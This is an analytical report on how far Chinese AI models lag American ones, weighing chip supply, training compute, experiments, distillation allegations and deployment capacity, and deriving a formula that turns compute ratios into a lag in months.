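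A 49-day run is practical, and 50,000 chips are about a sixth of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Experiments take more compute than the final run. Before that run, a developer tests designs and datasets on smaller models, and afterwards it needs additional compute for post-training. Cunningham estimates that the final run may account for a fifth or less of a programme's compute. At a fifth, the whole K3 programme would take about 245 days on 50,000 Ascend chips and 25 days on 50,000 GB300s.

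The gap in compute available for experiments can be larger than the gap in chip speed, because the final run takes up more of the slower cluster's time. Suppose that two developers each have 50,000 chips and each release a K3-sized model every six months. The developer with GB300s spends five days on the final run and has 177 days left, enough for experiments totalling 35 times the compute of the final run. The developer with Ascends has 133 days left, enough for 2.7 times. The chips differ about tenfold in training speed, but the compute available for experiments differs 13-fold. If both developers release a model every three months, the gap in experiment compute rises to 20-fold.

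Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is consistent with this. It came out three months after K3, with further post-training but no new pre-training run. A developer can also move smaller jobs to other hardware. Cunningham suggests that Chinese developers could use chips from makers such as Cambricon for evaluations and fine-tuning, and keep large Ascend clusters for the main run. On this estimate, 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s, available for much of a year, could support a mostly domestic programme on the scale of K3.

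So weak chips do not prevent a strong model, but they reduce the number of ideas a developer can test.

### What Chinese developers say limits them

The heads of Chinese AI companies generally name computing power as their main constraint. At an event in Shanghai on 6 December 2026, Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, gave the company's new M4 model a score of 50 out of 100. Chi and Xu report that he attributed the score to limited computing power, which he called the biggest constraint in building the model.

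MiniMax responded by redesigning the model. M4's attention mechanism uses only about 0.2 per cent of the data in its calculations, and some of the computation directly uses solid-state drives, which are much cheaper than the memory on AI chips. Yan said that M4's overall efficiency had risen 55-fold in two months. That figure probably describes running the model rather than training it, because both changes mainly reduce the cost of handling long texts. A gain that large in training would outweigh Nvidia's whole advantage per chip.

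DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made a similar complaint in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, saying that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. A more detailed account comes from a transcript of a private meeting in July 2026, at which Liang answered investors' questions for about four hours. The transcript spread online, but DeepSeek did not release it. Bloomberg reported that the company had paused its next fundraising round and that Liang was frustrated by the leak. This is good evidence that the meeting took place, but it does not confirm the transcript's wording.

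According to the transcript, DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which Liang considered equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. That ratio of four to one is reasonable for inference, but at Cunningham's ratio of eight to ten Huawei chips per Nvidia chip for frontier training, the same allocation would be equivalent to 1,600 to 2,000 of Nvidia's. If the figure is right, Huawei's chips alone gave DeepSeek a small fraction of the computing power that the leading American companies have. The figure does not include any Nvidia chips that DeepSeek owns or rents.

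Founders have reasons to blame a chip shortage, since it excuses a disappointing model and supports a request for more money or a larger allocation of chips. DeepSeek's prices are harder to dismiss as evidence of a shortage. Baptista reports that V4 Pro cost up to 12 times as much as Flash, and that DeepSeek attributed this to "constraints in high-end compute capacity". Pro has only 3.8 times as many active parameters, so the extra computation per token probably explains only part of the price difference. DeepSeek seems to have used the higher price to limit demand that it couldn't meet, and it expected to cut the price once Huawei's 950 systems arrived in large numbers.

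### Developers that can buy the best chips

Strong chips are not enough to produce a strong model. xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, has the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2, and carried out the largest training run with a well-supported compute estimate, but it does not lead the field. The table below gives each model's lag behind the trend line for the American frontier. It uses Epoch AI's compute estimates and capability index where they exist, along with Cunningham's estimate for Kimi K3 and the calculation above for V4.

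| Model | Developer | Release | Compute (FLOP) | Lag at release (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 2 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | about 4 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | about 1 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 5 |

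In July 2025, xAI used about a hundred times as much compute as Alibaba and was about three months closer to the frontier. That advantage is real but small for the money spent. DeepSeek and xAI were both founded in 2023, and DeepSeek reached the level of Grok 3 before xAI did.

More chips have not put xAI ahead since then. *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is "Not as Good" as Anthropic Rival*, a November 2026 article in International Business Times UK, reports Musk's view that the company's next model, then unreleased, was weaker than Claude Opus 5.5. The admission is credible because Musk had a strong commercial reason to say the opposite. His prediction that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months is much less reliable. Anthropic also has large numbers of chips, so the case shows only that the developer with the biggest site doesn't necessarily have the best model.

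Mistral, by contrast, can buy any chip but has bought relatively few. It announced in December 2025 that it had trained its Large 3 model on 3,000 Nvidia H200s. On paper, those chips perform about 3 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations a second. Meituan is under export controls, but its 50,000 chips, if they were 910Bs, perform about five times as many.

Mistral has since released a larger model, which The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* dates to late October 2026. The total parameter count alone does not give the training compute. The clearest measurement of Mistral's position is still the 15-month lag of Medium 3.5 in April 2026, compared with nine months for DeepSeek V4.

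Amazon has far more computing power than Mistral and designs its own AI chips. On 1 December 2026 it released Ergo, a model that anyone can download, as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* reports that Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. Although Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, Ergo scored lower on two coding tests than Kimi K3.1 Pro, an earlier model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. These results are weak evidence about the best model Amazon could build, because it designed Ergo to be cheap and fast.

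### A state-backed programme in the United Arab Emirates

Governments have also funded attempts to train leading models on Nvidia chips. One of the best-documented is the Falcon series from the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by the government of Abu Dhabi. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Almazrouei and colleagues, describes how the institute trained Falcon 180B on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s, which it rented from Amazon. The model has 180 billion parameters, all of them active, and the institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, using about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

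Falcon 180B came out in September 2023, and Almazrouei and colleagues ranked it among the world's three best language models, with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. But it scored about 70 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while GPT-4 had scored about 86 per cent six months earlier. Training GPT-4 took more than five times as much compute, which could explain much of the difference.

Compute cannot explain why DeepSeek-V3 outscored Falcon 180B. DeepSeek-V3 scored about 87 per cent on the same exam 15 months later, although DeepSeek trained it with slightly less compute, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek used half as many chips, 2,048 H800s, but each was about three times as fast as an A100. The higher score came from methods and data that DeepSeek had developed or adopted in the meantime.

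The institute did not keep up with the frontier. In December 2024, the month DeepSeek released V3, it announced Falcon 3, a family of small models. In the main run, it trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens, using 1,024 H100s. This took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a fifth of the compute used for either Falcon 180B or DeepSeek-V3. American export rules may have had some influence, as exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips to the Emirates since October 2023. But 1,024 H100s running for three months at 40 per cent utilisation could have matched the compute of DeepSeek-V3, so the institute evidently chose to build smaller models.

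### What single cases can and cannot establish

One success is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible. If Meituan's account is true, LongCat-2.0 shows that a company can pre-train a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on Chinese chips. xAI and Mistral are counterexamples to the claim that the best chips guarantee the best model.

The cases above include four successful projects on domestic chips (LongCat-2.0, LongCat-2.5, China Telecom's model and Seed-OSS) and one reported failure, at DeepSeek. They cannot show how often such attempts succeed, because companies announce their successes and seldom mention runs they abandoned. The DeepSeek failure became public only through anonymous sources.

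These cases also cannot show how much capability a developer loses for each chip it lacks. Meituan and DeepSeek differ in staff, data and aims as well as in chips, and so do Mistral and Moonshot. The developers that trail despite good access to chips are also a selected group, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the same access and lead the field. No developer has reached the frontier without many thousands of advanced chips. The evidence is consistent with large numbers of chips being necessary but not sufficient for reaching the frontier.

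A better test would follow one developer as it changed chips and kept most of its staff and methods. DeepSeek may soon provide one by training its V5 model on Huawei chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the plan to industry sources quoted in a Chinese financial newspaper. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, writes that the Ascend 950 would be the main training chip. If DeepSeek goes ahead and discloses its compute, comparing V5 with V4 would give the first direct measure of how much the switch sets back a leading Chinese developer.

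## What training compute leaves out

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used almost eight times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used to train GPT-5 a month later. Yet OpenAI had nearly three times xAI's total computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI used most of it for work that training compute excludes, such as running experiments and answering questions from about a billion users. Because of these omissions, a gap in training compute can overstate or understate the gap in capability.

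### Experiments

Epoch AI estimates the computing power that five leading American developers used for research, training and inference combined in December 2025.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100e) | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
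| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference. The year before, R&D had the larger share. Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, and $4.1 billion of that, or 60 per cent, went on training models, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI.

Final training runs account for a small part of R&D compute. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final run for each model that OpenAI released between April 2024 and March 2025, and compared the total with the company's reported spending. The final runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. Their share of the operations performed was probably larger, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

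A follower might use less compute on experiments by copying methods that others have tested. If the final run takes a fifth of the follower's R&D compute but only a tenth of the leader's, a 20-fold gap between their final runs means a 40-fold gap in R&D compute. But the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI adds that leaders can copy followers too, especially when the followers release their models openly.

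Leaving out experiments probably understates the compute gap. Test scores already include the benefits of past experiments, so the omission doesn't hide any of today's capability gap. Current experiments will affect that gap later, when the developer that tested more ideas trains its next model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more total compute, including experiments, to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller.

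### Reinforcement learning and reasoning at run time

AI capability began improving faster in 2024 without a matching jump in training compute. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon began growing 40 per cent faster that October. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time.

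Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the apparent acceleration was real. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures of capability. They fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test.

Progress had clearly accelerated on three measures: the ECI, the time horizon and a combined index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best predictions on these measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

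The fourth measure, an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The index also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed an acceleration. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically. Progress may not have sped up as much in fields where answers are harder to check.

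Two OpenAI models show how much post-training can add. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss, as Lorica noted, but o3 scores 18 points higher on Epoch AI's index. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, a developer would need about 110 times the training compute to gain as much from scale alone.

Post-training also accounts for much of the progress in open-weight models, and most of the best of these are Chinese. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each one's ECI from its release date and the loss of its base model, the version produced by pre-training. Among models with the same base loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the open-weight frontier. About half of the progress (95 per cent interval: 35 to 75 per cent) therefore came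 from something other than better text prediction.

The acceleration didn't reach every developer at once. The writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 change was mainly OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, so a shortage of chips did not keep it from adopting the method early. In this period, the gap in pre-training compute overstated the capability gap, because reinforcement learning improved models with little compute. That advantage should shrink as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning.

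Training compute excludes the operations a model uses to reason and answer questions at run time, and a benchmark needs very few of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote 150 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis index. With K3's 104 billion active parameters, that takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a millionth of K3's estimated pre-training compute. Even a developer short of chips easily has enough compute to run the benchmark.

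### Pre-training efficiency

In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's pre-training losses on a sample of the company's own code that the models had not seen. To calculate the loss, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token, then averages the results over the whole text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). The table gives the main figures, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), with the typical probability that each loss implies.

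| Model or milestone | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The loss hardly changed for almost three years. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 predicted the code only slightly better than GPT-4. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), he concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, came from post-training and reasoning. Pre-training began improving again with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation organisation METR, put the turning point in February 2026. Since then the loss has fallen about seven times as fast as before.

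A forecast based only on FLOP would have been wrong in both periods. Under the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, increasing compute fivefold in a year lowers a loss of 0.9 by about 0.07. The actual yearly fall was less than a third of that before 2026 and more than twice that afterwards. OpenAI would have had to increase its compute about 45-fold a year to produce the recent rate by scale alone. These numbers are rough because the scaling law came from small models and ordinary web text.

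Over the whole period, though, the forecast would have been too optimistic. Fivefold annual growth from GPT-4's release in March 2023 would have lowered the loss to about 0.68 by November 2026, well below the 0.76 of the model behind OpenAI's mathematical results.

This fits an explanation that gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied the research it had accumulated all at once. The first result, according to gw, was a model code-named Spud, around March 2026. If gw is right, much of the acceleration was a delayed gain that OpenAI cannot repeat. A lasting increase in the rate of algorithmic progress would look the same in the data so far.

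The measurements are also open to doubt. The sample of code is small, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and recent models may train on more code. The last problem may be minor, since Ivanov got similar results for open-weight models with code, web pages and other text. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training FLOP, but OpenAI has not published its FLOP figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from larger runs. Kaplan published Anthropic's losses in December, but they don't settle the question because different companies' losses aren't directly comparable.

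Open-weight models allow better comparisons. The American start-up Magic tested its pre-training method against several of them on text it had kept out of its training data. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that Magic's method needed about a fiftieth of the compute to match DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model on private code. The saving ranged from 21-fold on mathematics papers to 127-fold on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Magic chose the tests and concentrates on coding and AI research, so the average saving across all subjects may be smaller. Even a 20-fold saving would offset the whole compute gap between the largest well-supported American and Chinese runs.

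Chinese developers have become more efficient too. Magic cites evidence that Kimi K3's pre-training was 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2's. K3 also used about 5.7 times as much compute, so its effective compute was about 14 times as high. At 9 points per tenfold increase, that would add 10 points to the ECI, close to the 11-point gap between K3 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The match is partly luck, because it leaves almost none of the gap to be explained by improvements in post-training.

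A raw FLOP ratio overstates the capability gap if the follower has more efficient pre-training methods than the leader, and understates it if the leader's methods are more efficient. OpenAI's recent efficiency gains could widen the gap if its methods stay secret.

### Data and staff

In the small experiments by Patel and Han, better public datasets cut the compute needed for a given result 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, while better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so a developer could benefit from better data without changing its model design.

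Developers in both countries can use public datasets, so this part of progress contributes little to any capability gap between them. But it makes training compute a worse guide to capability, since two runs with the same number of operations can use very different data. Patel and Han caution that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text as well. They also note that better model designs have made very large training runs possible, a benefit their small experiments could not measure.

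There is much less evidence on staff. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai put compute at 57 to 70 per cent of total spending, so all three spend more on compute than on people, though spending doesn't measure what researchers contribute.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers or judgements. The new model's training compute excludes the operations used to train the stronger model.

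DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 measured the benefit of training a small model on a stronger model's outputs. Large-scale reinforcement learning brought a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to 47 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, while training it instead on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 brought it to 73 per cent.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. It reported that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a congressional committee. Both companies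 compete with the developers they accused, and outsiders cannot check their account records.

DeepSeek had answered earlier accusations in the version of its R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025. It said it had not deliberately included OpenAI's outputs in V3's pre-training data, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. That statement doesn't address Anthropic's later claims about Claude.

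If Anthropic's figures are right, distillation could have helped Moonshot and MiniMax considerably. Moonshot had about four times as many exchanges as there were examples in DeepSeek's experiment, and MiniMax had about 16 times as many. DeepSeek itself had less than a fifth as many exchanges as examples in that experiment, too few to explain much of its progress unless it also used other models or accounts that Anthropic did not detect.

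Ivanov's results suggest that distillation during post-training could account for at most roughly half of recent open-weight progress, because it would raise scores without improving the base model's loss. The true share is probably much smaller, since that half also includes gains from the developers' own reinforcement learning. But copied answers can also enter pre-training data, which this limit doesn't cover.

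Other evidence suggests that distillation is only part of the explanation. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its first reasoning models, so DeepSeek could not simply copy it to build R1. Many developers around the world can query American models, yet most are well behind Moonshot and DeepSeek.

In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The developer benefits from the compute used to train the teacher, but its own total doesn't include that compute, so the gap in training compute overstates the gap in capability. Distillation also helps explain why a follower can stay months behind the leader without overtaking it. Imitation works best for skills the teacher already has, and the follower usually has to wait for the teacher's release.

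American companies have been making their models harder to access. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving any company majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever it is based, though users can get around such a ban with fraudulent accounts. Withholding a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, is more effective because outsiders cannot query it.

At most, a complete block would remove all 6.9 points a year that open-weight models gain without better pre-training, cutting their progress to 6.4 points a year. If the American frontier kept gaining 14 points a year, the lag would grow by about six and a half months every year. The actual effect should be much smaller, because Chinese developers would still have their own reinforcement learning and could learn from one another's open models.

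### Deployment

Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND argued in May 2025 that America's main advantage was its total computing power, even if Chinese models caught up. One well-supplied company can train a strong model with a small part of a country's chips, but running that model for a whole economy takes far more. The country with more chips can serve more people, run more AI agents and let models reason for longer on each task.

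A model the size of Kimi K3 needs about 2.1 × 10¹¹ operations per token. At 20 per cent utilisation and with 8-bit arithmetic, a million H100s could produce about 1.9 billion tokens a second, enough to run 38 million copies at 50 tokens a second each. A country with a fifth as many chips could run about 8 million copies. Long conversations would lower both numbers, but their ratio would stay about the same.

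The United States has much more AI computing capacity than China. The five American developers in the table above had about 6.1 million H100e between them at the end of 2025. All the AI chips in China came to between 1.1 and 3.9 million H100e in early 2026, including those used for purposes such as recommending videos.

Usage figures from mid-2025 support Heim's argument. China's National Data Administration reported that the country was using more than 30 trillion tokens a day at the end of June. Google reported about 980 trillion a month in July, or 32 trillion a day, so one American company was processing about as many tokens as all of China. The comparison is rough because the two counts may cover different services, and a token from a small model takes much less compute than one from a large model.

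Many Chinese models are cheap to use, which is harder to reconcile with the argument, since scarcer computing power should raise prices. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, cost less than a comparable American model on most of CAISI's tests. But low prices can reflect efficient models or thin profit margins as well as plentiful chips, and a shortage can also show up as usage limits or slower service. According to DeepSeek, V4 Pro's price did reflect a shortage of computing power.

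American companies are short of chips too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, probably because of demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. But American companies have more ways to respond. Anthropic agreed to rent part of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre and all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100e, almost four times the computing power of Huawei's Horinger site. Huawei, by contrast, postponed overseas sales of its AI systems because it could not meet demand in China.

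The shortage may matter more as agents become common. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips evidently run agents better than their peak speed suggests, which favours countries that can buy them. But Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's in inference than in training, so the same chips may leave a smaller gap in deployment than in frontier training.

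Open weights weaken Heim's argument in one respect. An American or European company can download a Chinese model and run it on Nvidia chips, so how widely the model is used doesn't depend only on China's computing power. But foreign hosts can't easily relieve computing shortages inside China, particularly for companies that need to keep their data in the country. A capability lag of a few months understates the American advantage in the services a country can run on its own hardware.

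## Predicting the capability lag from the hardware gap

A short formula converts a compute ratio into a lag in months. It gives lags of five to eighteen months for the published ratios between the United States and China, so the result depends more on the choice of ratio than on any other part of the calculation.

### A formula for the lag

Suppose the leader's training compute grows by a factor g each year, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor a each year. The leader's effective compute then grows by a factor of g × a each year. The follower trains with 1/R of the compute that the leader uses at the same date, and it gets each new method d years late. Its effective compute is therefore smaller than the leader's by a factor of R × a^d. The lag L, in years, is the time the leader took to grow by that factor:

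(g × a)^L = R × a^d

Taking logarithms gives

L = (ln R + d × ln a) / ln(g × a)

This is a backward-looking lag, and it holds under these assumptions:

- Capability depends only on effective compute, in the same way for both developers.
- The leader's compute and methods improved at steady rates throughout the period of the lag.
- A new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.
- The follower adopts all of the leader's methods after d years and has none of its own.
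- Both developers build the best model they can and release it at once.

None of these is quite true. For example, Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods save more compute at larger scale. American companies also hold models back from release.

The measured trend is for compute to grow fivefold a year (g = 5). A threefold yearly gain from better methods (a = 3) is near the low end of the published estimates. Together, these make effective compute grow 15-fold a year. If methods reach the follower immediately (d = 0), Nvidia's 3.4-fold advantage in speed per dollar gives a lag of ln 3.4 / ln 15 = 0.45 years, or about five months.

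| Compute ratio | R | Lag (months) | Lag without algorithmic progress (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per dollar, Nvidia and Huawei | 3.4 | 5 | 9 |
| Installed computing power, early 2025 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Training runs, Grok 4 and Kimi K3 | 21 | 13 | 23 |
| Yearly output, Nvidia and Huawei | 25 | 14 | 24 |
| Training runs, Mythos 5 and Kimi K3 | 54 | 18 | 30 |

The last column sets a = 1. Shared progress in methods shortens the lag because it makes the whole frontier move faster, so the leader passed the follower's current level more recently.

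If methods reach the follower six months late, the lag is 2.4 months longer, whatever the compute ratio. If the ratio doubles every year, the lag grows by about three months a year (ln 2 / ln 15 years).

Slower growth in compute also lengthens the lag. If the leader's training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which chip sales have been growing, a fivefold ratio would mean a lag of almost ten months instead of seven. China's lag in months could therefore grow even if the capability gap stayed the same.

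### Why four years of chips can equal seven months of models

The same arithmetic largely explains how chips can lag by four years while capabilities lag by months. Nvidia's B300 is about five times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950DT at 8-bit calculations. The speed of the chips used in large training runs has grown 1.41-fold a year, and at that rate a fivefold improvement takes 4.7 years. Effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so a fivefold increase takes seven months.

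A fivefold gap equals nearly five years of chip progress but seven months of model progress. This difference is not evidence that chips matter little.

### Which ratio is the hardware gap

Most measurements, including Epoch AI's, put Chinese models five to eight months behind. Under the formula, those lags correspond to compute ratios of about 3 to 6. The ratios for speed per dollar and installed computing power both fall in that range.

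The agreement for speed per dollar is probably chance. An advantage in speed per dollar equals an advantage in compute only if both sides spend the same amount, but in December 2025 McGuire put American cloud companies' investment in AI data centres at seven times that of their Chinese competitors. Multiplying this by the 3.4-fold advantage in speed per dollar gives a compute ratio of 24, which corresponds to a predicted lag of 14 months.

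Installed computing power is a better basis for predicting the lag, because it includes the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies own. But the fivefold ratio is a national figure from incomplete public records, and one training run uses only a small part of a country's chips. There are also so many ratios to choose from that a forecaster can nearly always find one that fits the capability lag.

The derivation requires the ratio of compute between training runs, but with that ratio the formula overestimates the lag. It predicts an 18-month lag for Kimi K3. Eighteen months before K3 came out, the best American model was OpenAI's o1, which scores 142.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in Epoch AI's data. K3 scores 157.3, so the formula misses by almost 15 points, or about a year of progress at the frontier. It also predicts a 12-month lag for Kimi K2 Thinking, which used a sixteenth of GPT-5's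 compute and was about six months behind.

### Why the larger ratios give too long a lag

Part of the error may be in the American figures. The compute estimate for Mythos 5 is informal, and Grok 4 used almost eight times as much compute as GPT-5 for roughly the same capability. If K3's five-month lag is right, Moonshot would have had to reach the same capability with about a seventh of the compute needed by a developer with xAI's efficiency and up-to-date methods. That is a large advantage, but OpenAI had about the same advantage over xAI a year earlier. Against Mythos 5, Moonshot would have needed a 17-fold advantage, which is much harder to believe.

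Methods may also improve faster than threefold a year. At tenfold, the high end of the central estimates, the yearly-output ratio gives a lag of 10 months and the Mythos 5 ratio gives 12. But faster progress can't remove the whole error, because methods would have to improve almost 3,000-fold a year to turn a 54-fold ratio into a five-month lag.

The ECI allows the conversion without assuming values for g and a. Ten times the compute adds about 9 points, and the frontier gains 14 points a year. A 25-fold ratio therefore corresponds to 12.6 points, or 11 months, and a 54-fold ratio to 15.6 points, or 13 months. These lags are shorter because the frontier's recent gains came partly from reasoning models, which raised scores without much extra training compute. They are still much longer than the measured lag.

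The yearly-output ratio has a different fault. It is based on Huawei's output, so it omits the Nvidia chips that Chinese developers can also use. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports that Moonshot has also faced allegations that it used export-controlled Nvidia hardware for the model.

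The formula omits distillation, which gives the follower some of the benefit of the leader's compute. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated ways to train models on American models' output, as China tried to offset the chip controls. The review shows that the practice is widespread, but it doesn't measure how many months distillation saves.

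### How earlier forecasts turned out

The US government relied on the scaling laws when it restricted chip exports in October 2022. If larger training runs produced better models, a country without the best chips would struggle to build and run advanced AI. Chris Miller's review for AI Frontiers, *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (July 2025), found that the controls had badly slowed Chinese chipmaking but had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models.

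That verdict is fair for the period it covers, but the 2022 argument was about direction and did not specify a number of months. Chinese models have stayed behind American ones throughout, and nobody knows how good they would have been with free access to chips. The evidence counts against the strong version of the argument, in which the controls would keep China years behind, but does much less to settle whether they set China back by a few months.

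CSIS was more specific, arguing that China could probably already build clusters to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips, and might keep pace as American clusters grew to between 300,000 and a million. Huawei's Horinger site, with about 113,000 Ascend chips, reaches the 100,000-chip mark. However, no publicly known Chinese training run has come close to the largest American ones, so China seems to have built the cluster but not used it as CSIS expected.

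AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has the best forecasting record. Its compute forecast counted Chinese-made chips, smuggled chips and legal purchases. It predicted that in mid-2026 China would have about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, domestic chips about three years behind the frontier and models about six months behind. Estimates for 2026 put China's share at 5 to 19 per cent, the chip lag at four years and the model lag at five to eight months. The scenario somewhat overestimated Huawei's chips and was about right on the rest. Because the three numbers are related, they amount to one success, which is encouraging but little evidence that the forecast's later, more dramatic stages will prove accurate.

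Many people also expected Nvidia's Blackwell chips to widen the gap in 2026, because American developers would train their next models on large Blackwell clusters while Chinese companies could not legally buy the chips. AI Frontiers wrote more cautiously in July 2025 that American firms might build far larger clusters over the next year or two and train much better systems, although the trend of the previous three years pointed the other way.

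For public models, the prediction looked right in the spring but no longer did by the summer. On the ECI, the lag grew from about four months in July 2025 to more than seven in April 2026, then fell to five when Moonshot released K3. In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. The forecast is hard to evaluate because American companies were withholding stronger models and a US official alleged that DeepSeek had trained on Blackwell chips. The gap on Artificial Analysis's index then widened between October and December, which could be a delayed appearance of the predicted effect or the result of a change in the index.

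Predictions that China would take the lead have fared no better. In October 2025, Air Street Press (2025) listed "A Chinese lab tops a global leaderboard" among its predictions for the following year. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* requires first place on a broad, widely followed ranking, such as LMArena or the Artificial Analysis index, and excludes wins on narrow tasks, so GLM-5.2's coding result doesn't count. When the page was last updated, Chinese models had reached the top five on LMArena but not first place. Kimi K3.1 Pro came second on the Artificial Analysis index in October 2026.

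In July, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts' view that K3 could narrow the gap to "weeks". K3 nearly did so on the Artificial Analysis index, with a lag of five to seven weeks, but it did not on the ECI.

In December 2025, McGuire forecast that Chinese developers would close the gap with American models much faster if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026. Divided equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, the chips would give each company 750,000, enough for a single data centre three times as powerful as the largest at the time.

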